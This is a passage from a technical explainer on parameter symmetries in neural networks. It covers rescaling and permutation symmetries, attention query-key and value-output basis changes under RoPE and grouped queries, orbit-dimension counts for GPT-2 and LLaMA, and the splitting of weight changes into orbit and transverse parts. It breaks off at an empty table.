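# Parameter symmetries in neural networks and why predictions do not respond to motion along symmetry orbits

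## Weights, predictions and the map between them

A neural network is a function whose output depends on a list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. The weights determine the function, but in most architectures many different weight settings give exactly the same function. A parameter symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Researchers study these symmetries to learn how much of a network's description is redundant, and whether differences between equivalent settings affect training and measurement.

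Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) calls the weights "un-identified", a statistical term meaning that no amount of input-output data could single out one setting. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, only relabels them and leaves the mapping from input to output unchanged. Other symmetries are continuous, and these matter for small weight changes because they can move the weights by arbitrarily small amounts, while a swap moves them to a distant setting.

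The smallest network with a continuous symmetry has two weights:

f(x) = abx

A network with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input x by b in the first layer and multiplies the result by a in the second. It computes f(x) = 2x when (a, b) is (2, 1), (4, 0.5) or (√2, √2). The network is too simple for practical use, but theorists keep returning to it because every quantity has a closed form. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, use it to work out which weights training reaches when the target is multiplication by a constant. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, use it to study training with steps so large that the weights oscillate.

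### The prediction map

Put all D weights of a network into one vector θ. Each possible θ is then a point in a D-dimensional space, the weight space, and training traces a path through it. For the two-weight network θ = (a, b) and the weight space is an ordinary plane. What anybody wants from the network, though, is the function f_θ that the weights compute. The prediction map Φ connects the two:

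Φ(θ) = f_θ

In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) call this the realization map. The fibre of a function is their term for the set of all weight vectors that the map sends to it. The fibre of f(x) = 2x consists of every (a, b) with ab = 2. This is a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

A function has an output for each of infinitely many inputs, which makes Φ awkward to compute with. A second version of the map avoids the problem. Choose n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and record only the outputs on those:

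Φ(θ) = (f_θ(x₁), …, f_θ(xₙ))

Φ now maps the D parameters to n outputs. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) define both versions of Φ and prefer this one for studying training, because standard training objectives depend on θ only through those n outputs. With the inputs 1 and 3, the two-weight network gives Φ(a, b) = (ab, 3ab).

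The two versions can disagree about which settings are equivalent. Suppose the only recorded input is 0. Every setting of the two-weight network then predicts 0, so (2, 1) and (5, 7) look equivalent, although the first computes 2x and the second 35x. A single nonzero input is enough to tell them apart, because the output then determines the product ab. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a functional symmetry, which preserves the output on all inputs, from a data-dependent symmetry, which preserves it on a given batch but may change it on other inputs. The 2026 paper *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* uses the functional sense, which suits claims about predictions best because it also holds for inputs that have not yet been recorded.

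A loss symmetry is a looser notion still, since it has to preserve only the loss, the number that measures how badly the outputs miss their targets. Suppose the one training example is x = 1 with target 0. Flipping the sign of a changes the function from 2x to −2x but leaves the squared error unchanged. Every functional symmetry is a loss symmetry, though this example shows that the converse is false.

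### Groups, actions and orbits

Doubling a and halving b takes (a, b) from (2, 1) to (4, 0.5). More generally, multiplying b by any number c > 0 and dividing a by c leaves the product ab unchanged, because (a/c)(cb) = ab.

The numbers c > 0 form a group. That means a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an identity element that does nothing, and an inverse for every element. Here the rule is multiplication, the identity is 1, and the inverse of c is 1/c. So far c is only a number and has nothing to do with a network. A group action supplies the connection by assigning to each group element a way of moving points:

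c · (a, b) = (a/c, cb)

Under a group action, the identity must leave every point fixed, and applying d and then c must have the same effect as applying the product cd. Both conditions hold here. For the second, both procedures take (a, b) to (a/(cd), cdb).

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, describes an orbit as the set of parameter vectors "reachable from one model" through the chosen function-preserving transformations. Starting from (2, 1), the reachable points are (2/c, c). For example, c = 1/2 gives (4, 0.5) and c = √2 gives (√2, √2). Over all c > 0, these points form the whole positive branch of the hyperbola ab = 2.

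The settings (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both compute 2x, but they lie on different branches of the fibre, and no positive c takes one to the other. If the group also includes negative values of c, the two branches form one orbit. An orbit therefore depends on the chosen group and can be smaller than the fibre that contains it. Dong and Cheng make the same point about the wider class of networks they study, where a fibre may contain settings that none of the listed symmetries connect.

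Kim points out that the rescaling by c and 1/c also occurs in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every output of the model unchanged.

### Small changes and the Jacobian

Training changes the weights in small steps, so it is useful to study directions of motion. A tangent vector is the velocity of a path at a point, which lists how fast each weight is changing there. Setting c = eᵗ turns the orbit through (a, b) into the path (ae⁻ᵗ, beᵗ), and differentiating at t = 0 gives the tangent vector (−a, b). At (2, 1) this is (−2, 1), so a is falling twice as fast as b is rising. Paths that leave the orbit also have tangent vectors. Any list of D numbers is a tangent vector at any θ, because the weights can move in any direction from θ.

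The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of Φ, with one row per input and one column per weight. For the two-weight network, the row for input x is (bx, ax). In *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026) read J by its columns, each of which shows how sensitive the function is to one weight. Multiplying J by a tangent vector v gives Jv, the rate at which the outputs change when the weights move with velocity v.

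A first-order statement ignores errors that shrink with the square of the step. For example, the step (−0.2, 0.1) from (2, 1) points along the orbit's tangent. It moves the weights to (1.8, 1.1) and lowers the slope of the function from 2 to 1.98. The slope changes slightly because the step is straight while the orbit curves. A step a tenth as long lowers the slope only to 1.9998, so the error is a hundred times smaller. By contrast, the step (0.2, 0.1) raises the slope to 2.42, and a tenth of that step still raises it by about 0.04. This change is roughly proportional to the step, and J captures it.

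The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. For J, these are the directions in which the weights can move with no first-order effect on the outputs, so they deserve the name invisible directions. In the two-weight network the orbit's tangent is one of them for every x:

J(−a, b) = (bx)(−a) + (ax)(b) = 0

The three settings compare as follows, with J evaluated at x = 1.

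| Weights (a, b) | Function | J = (b, a) | Tangent to the orbit (−a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2x | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| (4, 0.5) | 2x | (0.5, 4) | (−4, 0.5) |
| (√2, √2) | 2x | (√2, √2) | (−√2, √2) |

Φ has the same value in every row but J varies, so the same small change to the weights can affect the outputs of two networks differently even when they compute the same function. At (4, 0.5), the output is eight times as sensitive to b as to a, while at (√2, √2) it is equally sensitive to both.

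Adding inputs adds rows to J, but in the two-weight network every row is a multiple of (b, a), so a thousand inputs constrain the weights no more than one nonzero input does. The rank of J, its number of independent rows, stays at 1 unless both weights are zero. With two weights and rank 1, the kernel is one-dimensional, and the orbit's tangent spans it when a and b are nonzero. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby and colleagues, 2022) uses the same count for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. It takes the rank of J on a batch of inputs as the number of independent weight directions that change the outputs on that batch. In larger networks, the kernel can be larger than the space of symmetry directions. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis note that differentiating a symmetry always yields a vector in the kernel, but that a given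 family of symmetries need not account for all of it.

### Training as motion

Gradient descent is the basic training rule. It computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Suppose the two-weight network has one training example, the input 1 with target 3, and the loss is L = ½(ab − 3)². Its gradient is (ab − 3)(b, a), which equals (−1, −2) at (2, 1). With step size η = 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (2.1, 1.2), where the slope is 2.52, and the second raises the slope to about 2.81.

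Gradient flow is what remains when η shrinks towards zero and the jumps merge into a smooth curve, governed by the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

In the example, a grows at the rate (3 − ab)b and b at the rate (3 − ab)a. No one trains a real network this way, but theorists like the flow because calculus applies to it directly and because it is well behaved. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that if the loss function is bounded below and its gradient varies smoothly enough, the flow has exactly one solution from any starting weights, and that solution continues for all time. Networks with smooth activation functions, trained on the usual smooth losses, meet these conditions.

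### Symmetries of the data

"Symmetry" has a second, more familiar use in machine learning. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when rotated by ten degrees, and engineers often design or train image classifiers to give the same answer for the rotated picture. This rotation acts on the input x, whereas a parameter symmetry acts on θ. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Galley, Shahverdi and Flinth, 2026) describes symmetries in the data as "of a different nature" from those in the weights, and Dong and Cheng make the same distinction.

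In the two-weight network, replacing x by −x changes the sign of the output. This is true for both 2x and 35x, so it doesn't help determine which weight settings are equivalent. Tripling the input turns 2x into 6x. Changing the weights from (2, 1) to (6, 1) has the same effect, but moves them off the original orbit. Shifting the input by 1 turns 2x into 2x + 2, which the network cannot compute for any a and b. Muriithi and colleagues give a first-order test: a change in the weights can reproduce an input transformation to first order only if the transformation's first-order effect on the function has the form Jv for some v. The shift fails this test because its first-order effect is to add a constant, while Jv in the two-weight network is always a multiple of x.

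Some symmetries change the input and the weights together. For example, doubling x while halving b preserves the output, although neither change does so alone unless the output is zero. Zhao and colleagues discuss joint transformations of this type. Galley and colleagues ask whether symmetric training data can create new quantities that gradient flow holds constant. They find that it can in certain networks trained with mean squared error. They also prove that it does not, for almost all starting weights, when the symmetry group is finite and the loss belongs to a class that includes the logistic loss. These results concern special data, whereas a parameter symmetry comes from the architecture and does not depend on the data.

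### The question

Suppose the weights move from θ by a small change v. The table shows that at (2, 1), the part of v along (−2, 1) does not change the predictions to first order. In a network with millions of weights, we cannot read the kernel of J off a table, but we can find some of it from known symmetries without computing J. Dong and Cheng prove that where the symmetries give the whole kernel, only the part of v that points across the orbit changes the predictions to first order. Using this result requires knowing which symmetries a given architecture has.

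## Which weight changes leave a network's function unchanged

Most known parameter symmetries work like the rescaling of the two-weight network. A change to one layer's weights alters the hidden values, and a matching change to the next layer's weights cancels the effect. Which changes can be cancelled depends on the operations the network applies between the two layers.

### Changes that cancel across an activation function

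Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). The matrix W₁ holds the incoming weights, one row per hidden unit, and W₂ holds the outgoing weights. The activation function σ acts on each hidden value separately. Suppose an invertible matrix g has a partner ρ(g) such that, for every z,

σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z)

Suppose a network computes W₂σ(W₁x), and a matrix g satisfies σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z) for every z, where ρ(g) is an invertible matrix. Then replacing W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ preserves the function, because W₂ρ(g)⁻¹σ(gW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x). If the hidden units have biases, g multiplies those too. Zhao and colleagues use this method for a large part of their catalogue, and the main task is finding the matrices g that satisfy the condition for a given σ.

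Permuting the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged if every unit in the layer uses the same activation σ. For any permutation matrix g, σ(gz) = gσ(z), because applying σ to each entry gives the same result before or after reordering. For h hidden units, these matrices form the symmetric group S_h, which has h! elements.

Tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the sign of all of a hidden unit's incoming weights therefore flips the sign of its output, and flipping the sign of its outgoing weights cancels the change. Each unit can be flipped independently, so the sign flips of h hidden units form a group of 2^h elements.

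ReLU satisfies max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for every c > 0, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Each unit can have its own factor, so for h hidden units the symmetry group consists of lists of h positive numbers. Negative factors fail because ReLU maps 1 to 1 but −1 to 0 rather than −1. More generally, if an activation σ is homogeneous of degree α, meaning that σ(cz) = c^α σ(z) for every c > 0, the outgoing weights must be divided by c^α. The square of ReLU has degree 2, so doubling a unit's incoming weights requires dividing its outgoing weights by 4.

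GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, has no such rescaling. The function is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) leaves GELU layers out of its list of exact rescalings because GELU is not homogeneous. Rescaling by c > 0 would require a constant k such that GELU(cz) = k·GELU(z) for all z. For large positive z, Φ is close to 1, so k must equal c. The equation then reduces to Φ(cz) = Φ(z), which forces c = 1. At z = 1 with an outgoing weight of 1, doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one raises the unit's contribution from about 0.841 to 0.977, or 16%.

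If the two-weight network has an activation function between its weights, so that f(x) = aσ(bx), then which weight changes leave f unchanged depends on σ. For each σ, the table lists every setting of (a, b) that gives the same function as (2, 1).

| σ | Function | All settings with that function |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2x | (2/c, c) for every c ≠ 0 |
| ReLU | 2·max(0, x) | (2/c, c) for every c > 0 |
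| tanh | 2·tanh(x) | (2, 1) and (−2, −1) |
| GELU | 2·GELU(x) | (2, 1) only |

### Isolated settings and continuous orbits

When a network has a tanh between two weights, flipping the sign of both weights leaves its function unchanged, so the orbit is two isolated points. Permuting hidden units also moves the weights between isolated settings. These symmetry groups are discrete, so their orbits have no nonzero tangent vectors.

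The positive factors c for ReLU form a continuous group, or Lie group, whose elements make up a smooth space. Only continuous groups have directions of motion along an orbit, such as (−a, b). Zhao and colleagues describe continuous symmetries as extending a minimum of the loss into a connected set, and discrete symmetries as making separate copies of it. These copies matter a great deal when someone averages or compares two separately trained networks.

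A group can also have several continuous pieces. In the plain two-weight network, for example, the positive factors c form one piece and the negative factors form another. Only the piece containing the identity matters for small changes.

### What normalization and softmax remove

Some weight changes need no compensation in another layer because the next operation cancels them. Batch normalization subtracts from each hidden value its average over a batch of examples, then divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights w by c > 0 multiplies both the centered value and the standard deviation by c, so the output stays the same. The orbit of w is the ray of all its positive multiples, and the orbit direction at w is w itself. Layer normalization computes the average and standard deviation over the units of a single example, so the incoming weights of all those units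 must be multiplied by the same factor. In practice, both symmetries are slightly inexact because implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Adding t to every score multiplies each exponential and the total by eᵗ, which cancels in the division. If the scores are Wx, adding the same vector g to every row of W adds g·x to every score, so the probabilities do not change for any x. The symmetry group is the set of vectors g under addition.

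The orbits in these two cases are straight. A finite step along one of them changes the outputs by exactly nothing, unlike the step (−0.2, 0.1) in the two-weight network, which strayed slightly from its hyperbola. (For batch normalization the step must not shrink w past zero.)

### Products of matrices

With no activation function between the layers, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged for every invertible matrix g, because (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) = W₂W₁. The invertible h × h matrices form the general linear group GL_h, which has h² dimensions. The two-weight network is the case h = 1.

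In a linear network, the symmetry group of invertible matrices contains all the permutations of the hidden units, and the weights can reach some of these reorderings continuously. For example, a matrix that permutes three units in a cycle has determinant 1, so a continuous path of invertible matrices connects it to the identity. The weights can move along this path from one ordering to the other without changing the network's function. The known symmetries of a ReLU network contain no such path.

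Nonlinear networks can also contain products of matrices. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes a large weight matrix and adds a product BA to it, where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. Replacing (B, A) with (Bg⁻¹, gA) leaves the product unchanged for any invertible r × r matrix g. An adapter with r = 8 therefore has 64 dimensions of redundancy for each matrix it modifies.

Attention contains two such products per head. An attention head turns each token's vector x into a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The score between a query from x and a key from y is

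(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

Softmax converts one query's scores into weights, the head uses those weights to average the value vectors, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back to the model's main vector space. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so replacing (W_Q, W_K) with (SW_Q, S⁻ᵀW_K) leaves them unchanged for any invertible matrix S. Rescaling queries by c and keys by 1/c is the special case where S is a multiple of the identity. Because averaging is linear, replacing (W_V, W_O) with (SW_V, W_OS⁻¹) also leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible S. Morrow (2026) proves both results in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. Swapping whole heads also leaves the network's function unchanged, as swapping hidden units does.

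Morrow also finds that two of the bias vectors in attention are redundant. A key bias adds the same amount to all of one query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. A value bias passes through the averaging unchanged because the attention weights sum to 1, so the output layer's own bias can absorb it. The query bias does affect the function.

Many current language models replace the ReLU feed-forward layer by SwiGLU, which computes

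W₂[Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. With the gate fixed, the output is linear in W_up x. Kim therefore lists scaling W_up by c and W₂ by 1/c as an exact symmetry. The argument allows more than a single factor, because the multiplication is entry by entry: each hidden unit can have its own nonzero factor, including a negative one. It does not allow a general invertible matrix, since mixing the hidden values before the gate multiplies them gives a different answer from mixing them afterwards. The gate matrix has no rescaling of its own, for the same reason that GELU has none.

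### What rotary embeddings and grouped queries rule out

Attention needs some way to represent the order of the tokens. The original transformer adds a position vector to each input. This happens before attention begins, so it leaves the symmetries of attention as they were, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, point out. Most recent models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. RoPE splits a head's d dimensions into d/2 planes and rotates the query and the key in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between positions t and s becomes

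xᵀW_QᵀR(s − t)W_K y

with a rotation matrix R(s − t) now standing between the two weight matrices. Changing the basis by S turns the middle factor into SᵀR(s − t)S⁻ᵀ. This equals R(s − t) only if Sᵀ commutes with the rotation, and it has to do so for every distance s − t.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) identifies which matrices S leave attention scores unchanged under RoPE. When every plane rotates at a different frequency, S can only rotate and scale each plane separately, which is equivalent to multiplying each plane by a nonzero complex number. The symmetry group then has d dimensions instead of d², or 64 instead of 4,096 for a head of size 64. If several planes share a frequency, S can also mix those planes, so the group is larger. The value-output symmetry keeps its full size because RoPE does not change the values. However, the key bias is no longer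 redundant if the model adds it before the rotation, because its contribution to the score then varies with the key's position.

*GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method that rotates a model's internal bases so that its weights lose less accuracy when rounded to a few bits. The method uses the value-output rotations but skips the query-key ones, because RoPE leaves them only one free angle per plane, which is too few to suppress outlying values.

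Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. If S⁻ᵀ acts on the shared key matrix, S has to act on every query matrix in the group, or some of the attention scores will change. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves that the layer has one independent rotation per group instead of one per head. Kim finds the same reduction for scale factors. With 32 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups, the value-output symmetry drops from 32 × 128² = 524,288 dimensions per layer to 8 × 128² = 131,072.

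### Counting orbit dimensions

The dimension of an orbit is the dimension of the group minus the dimension of the stabilizer, the subgroup whose elements leave the weights unchanged. Usually the stabilizer has dimension zero, so the orbit has the same dimension as the group. The two-weight network at (0, 0) is an exception because every c fixes the origin, so the orbit is a single point although the group is one-dimensional. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) shows that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the dimension of the orbit is the dimension of the group minus the number of hidden units whose weights and bias are all zero.

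The table gives the count at typical weights. For products of matrices, this count applies when the matrices have full rank and the inner dimension is no larger than either outer dimension.

| Component | Group | Orbit dimension |
|---|---|---|
| h interchangeable hidden units | Permutations, S_h | 0 |
| h tanh units | Sign flips | 0 |
| h ReLU units | h positive factors | h |
| h units before batch normalization | h positive factors | h |
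| Softmax of Wx, with n inputs | Vectors under addition | n |
| Two linear layers with h units between them | GL_h | h² |
| LoRA adapter of rank r | GL_r | r² |
| Queries and keys, head size d | GL_d | d² |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | d/2 nonzero complex factors | d |
| Values and outputs, head size d | GL_d | d² |
| Linear path of SwiGLU, h units | h nonzero factors | h |

Suppose a ReLU network without biases has 784 inputs (one per pixel in a standard image of a handwritten digit), 1,000 hidden units and one output. It has 784 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 785,000 weights, and its orbits have 1,000 dimensions, about 0.13% of the total. Without the ReLU, the network's function is determined by a single row of 784 numbers, so 784,216 of the 785,000 dimensions are redundant. The group GL₁₀₀₀ has a million dimensions, more than the network has weights, so some of those dimensions must belong to the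 stabilizer, the transformations that leave the weights themselves unchanged.

GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has size 64. It uses position vectors rather than RoPE, so both products in each head have the full 64² dimensions:

12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

This is just under 1% of the model's 124 million weights. The redundant key and value biases add 2 × 768 per layer, or 18,432 in total. The feed-forward layers add no rescalings because they use GELU.

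The redundancy is larger as a share of the attention matrices alone. Morrow shows that this share is 1/(2H) for H heads that divide the model's width equally, which is 1/24 for GPT-2 small and would be one half for a single head of full width. With more heads, a larger share of the weights therefore affects the function. Morrow suggests that this could be part of why multi-head attention performs well, alongside the usual explanation that different heads attend to different things. The count alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

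*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) gives a higher figure for GPT-2, 1,473,409. The additional 293,761 dimensions come from rotating the vector space that all the layers read from and write to. This requires rotating the token embeddings at the input and undoing the rotation at the output. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both steps, and its final layer normalization multiplies each coordinate by a separate learned factor, so in general no single change to that matrix does both. The lower figure is therefore safer for GPT-2 as people actually use it.

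Van Nierop's figure of 201 million dimensions for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model also needs correcting, because it uses the full group GL_d for queries and keys, while LLaMA's RoPE allows only a smaller group. The model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of size 128, so the query-key part falls from about 84 million dimensions to 655,360, and the total falls to roughly 118 million.

### When the list is complete

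A list of symmetries is complete for a given function if the group they generate connects every pair of weight settings that compute it. For the two-weight network, rescaling is complete for every nonzero function. Suppose ab = a′b′ ≠ 0, and set c = b′/b. Then cb = b′ and a/c = ab/b′ = a′, so rescaling by c takes (a, b) to (a′, b′).

The proof fails for the zero function. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute it, but no c maps one to the other. The fibre consists of the two coordinate axes, which the group splits into three orbits: the origin, the rest of the horizontal axis, and the rest of the vertical axis. Completeness theorems for larger networks all include conditions that exclude such degenerate settings.

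**Tanh networks.** Sussmann's classical 1992 result covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and one output. It requires that every outgoing weight is nonzero, that every unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight, and that no two units have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. Two such networks that compute the same function have the same number of hidden units and differ only by permutations and sign flips. With h hidden units, the fibre is therefore a finite set of 2^h·h! points (48 for three units) and has no orbit directions. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) studied networks with several tanh layers. They proved that permutations and sign flips generate all analytic transformations (those given locally by convergent power series) that preserve the function at every weight setting. This leaves open whether two particular settings could compute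 the same function for some other reason. Zhao and colleagues credit Fefferman and Markel (1993) with ruling that out for tanh networks under further conditions.

**Attention.** Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that permuting heads and changing the query-key and value-output bases are the only symmetries of a multi-head attention layer without biases. Their theorem has three conditions:

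- The head sizes are no larger than the model's width.
- The products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V have the highest rank that the head sizes allow.
- No two heads in the same layer have the same product W_QᵀW_K.

The two layers also have to agree on inputs of every length. The proof first shows that the contributions of heads with different query-key products cannot add up to zero unless each one is zero. The two layers must therefore have the same products, up to the order of the heads, and linear algebra then determines how two factorizations of one product can differ. The heads need different query-key products because two heads with the same product attend to the same tokens, so adding any matrix to one head's value-output product and subtracting it from the other's would leave the layer's function unchanged. Randomly initialized weights satisfy the rank and distinctness conditions almost surely.

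Tran and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to attention with RoPE, where the query-key group is smaller. The four weight matrices of each head must have full rank, and the heads must differ in their query-key products once the rotations are included. Both theorems describe a single attention layer. Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

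**ReLU networks with one hidden layer.** ReLU resisted the older methods, many of which needed an analytic activation function. Ramakrishnan uses the kink at zero instead. For a network f(x) = Σ vᵢσ(aᵢ·x + bᵢ) + C, permutations and positive rescalings are the only symmetries under these conditions:

- Every outgoing weight vᵢ is nonzero.
- No two of the vectors (aᵢ, bᵢ) are multiples of each other, whether positive or negative.
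- No sum Σ βᵢvᵢaᵢ is zero, where each βᵢ is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one is nonzero.

Weights violate one of these conditions only if they satisfy a polynomial equation, so almost every setting meets all three. The theorem allows zero biases, so it covers almost every setting of the 784-input network above. At these settings, the network's 1,000 orbit dimensions account for all the continuous weight changes that preserve its output on every possible input.

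The third condition looks odd, but it excludes a real symmetry. ReLU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so reversing a unit's incoming weights and bias changes the function by a linear term, and the linear terms from several units can cancel. Ramakrishnan gives this pair:

f₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6

f₂ = σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

f₁ − f₂ is (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) + 4, which is zero for all inputs, yet no permutation or positive rescaling turns one network into the other. The example refutes a lemma in an earlier paper, *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023). It also shows that a condition in the survey by Zhao and colleagues is too weak. They report that shallow ReLU networks have no additional symmetries unless two units switch on and off along the same hyperplane, but the three units in this example switch along three different lines.

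Ramakrishnan proves that all further symmetries come from this identity, except the obvious ones that arise when a unit contributes nothing, has a constant output or duplicates another unit.

In deeper ReLU networks, changes other than permutations and rescalings can leave the function unchanged, even at weight settings that satisfy no special equation. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that most architectures have some weight settings where permutations and rescalings are the only such changes. But Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, find additional continuous symmetries in other regions of weight space, where a later layer hides part of what an earlier one computes.

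## Splitting a weight change into orbit and transverse parts

The symmetries listed so far are finite moves, such as doubling one weight and halving another. Differentiating a symmetry gives the velocity of motion along the orbit, and we can use these velocities to split any weight change into a part along the orbit and a part across it.

### Differentiating a symmetry

Let g(t) be a smooth path through the symmetry group that starts at the identity when t = 0. Applied to fixed weights θ, it gives a path g(t)·θ that stays in the orbit of θ, so the velocity of this path at t = 0 is tangent to the orbit. The derivative of g(t) at t = 0 is an infinitesimal generator. The generator is the same for all weights, but the tangent vector it produces depends on θ. In the two-weight network, the path c = e^{tξ} has the number ξ as its generator and produces the tangent vector ξ(−a, b).

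A layer of hidden units works the same way. Consider f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where σ is homogeneous of degree p (1 for ReLU, 2 for its square). Choose a number ξᵢ for each unit and rescale unit i by e^{tξᵢ}. The weights of the unit follow the path (e^{−ptξᵢ}aᵢ, e^{tξᵢ}wᵢ), and Dong and Cheng differentiate it at t = 0 to get

(−pξᵢaᵢ, ξᵢwᵢ)

Along the orbit, the incoming weights of unit i grow at relative rate ξᵢ and its outgoing weight shrinks at relative rate pξᵢ. For a ReLU unit (p = 1) with a = 5, w = (3, 4) and ξ = 1, the outgoing weight changes at rate −5 and the incoming weights at rate (3, 4). For squared ReLU (p = 2), the outgoing weight changes at rate −10 instead.

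For a matrix product BA with r hidden units between the factors, the symmetry replaces (B, A) with (Bg⁻¹, gA). Here the generator can be any r × r matrix M, even one with no inverse, because the matrix exponential e^{tM} = I + tM + t²M²/2 + … always has the inverse e^{−tM}. Differentiating (Be^{−tM}, e^{tM}A) at t = 0 gives

(−BM, MA)

If A changes at the rate MA and B changes at the rate −BM, the product BA changes at the rate (−BM)A + B(MA), which is zero. If M has a single 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this direction rescales one hidden unit. If the single 1 is instead in row 1, column 2, the direction adds the second row of A to the first and subtracts the first column of B from the second. A ReLU between the factors would rule out this second kind of direction.

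For the query and key matrices of an attention head, the orbit directions are (MW_Q, −MᵀW_K), where M is any d × d matrix. If the model uses rotary embeddings, M must also commute with the rotations.

Permutations contribute no directions, because a continuous path in a finite group that starts at the identity stays there. In a linear network, continuous paths along the orbit connect the weights to some of their reorderings, but the velocities along those paths already have the form (−BM, MA).

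### The vertical space

The vertical space V at θ is the set of tangent vectors that the generators produce there. It is a linear space because the vectors above are linear in ξ and in M. Its dimension is the dimension of the orbit, so generators that don't move the weights add nothing to it. For a matrix product, M leaves the weights fixed only if BM and MA are both zero. If either factor has rank r, the only such M is zero, so V has the full r² dimensions.

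In the ReLU network with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, an average of 0.13% of a random weight change's squared length lies in V. Without the ReLU, almost all of the squared length lies in V at typical weights.

### The horizontal space

By default, the horizontal space H consists of the weight changes at right angles to every vector in V, meaning those whose dot product with each one is zero.

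For rescaling, suppose a weight change alters the outgoing weight of unit i by sᵢ and its incoming weights by the vector uᵢ. The dot product with a vertical vector is

Σ ξᵢ(wᵢ·uᵢ − p aᵢsᵢ)

This has to vanish for every choice of the numbers ξᵢ, so each bracket must vanish separately:

wᵢ·uᵢ = p aᵢsᵢ

Turning a unit's incoming weights without changing their length or the outgoing weight meets the condition, because both sides are zero. This is expected because rescaling changes the length of wᵢ but not its direction.

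For a matrix product, let E be the change in B and F the change in A. The dot product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their entries, which equals the trace tr(XᵀY). The dot product of (E, F) with (−BM, MA) is therefore

−tr(EᵀBM) + tr(FᵀMA) = tr(M(AFᵀ − EᵀB))

It vanishes for every M only if AFᵀ = EᵀB, or equivalently

BᵀE = FAᵀ

These are r² equations, one for each vertical dimension. In the two-weight network they reduce to aE = bF. At (2, 1) this gives F = 2E, so H consists of the multiples of (1, 2).

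### Computing the two parts

Put a basis of V into the columns of a matrix T. For a weight change v, the vertical part v_V is the combination of those columns that lies closest to v, an ordinary least-squares problem. Its solution is

v_V = T(TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀv

v_H = v − v_V

At (2, 1), T is the single column (−2, 1). Suppose the weight change is v = (1, 0), which raises a and leaves b alone. The dot product of v with (−2, 1) is −2, and the squared length of (−2, 1) is 5, so the vertical part is −0.4 times (−2, 1):

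(1, 0) = (0.8, −0.4) + (0.2, 0.4)

The first term is vertical and the second is horizontal. Their squared lengths are 0.8 and 0.2, so four fifths of this change runs along the orbit. The split of the same change is different at other points of the orbit:

| Weights (a, b) | Vertical part of (1, 0) | Horizontal part of (1, 0) | Vertical share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
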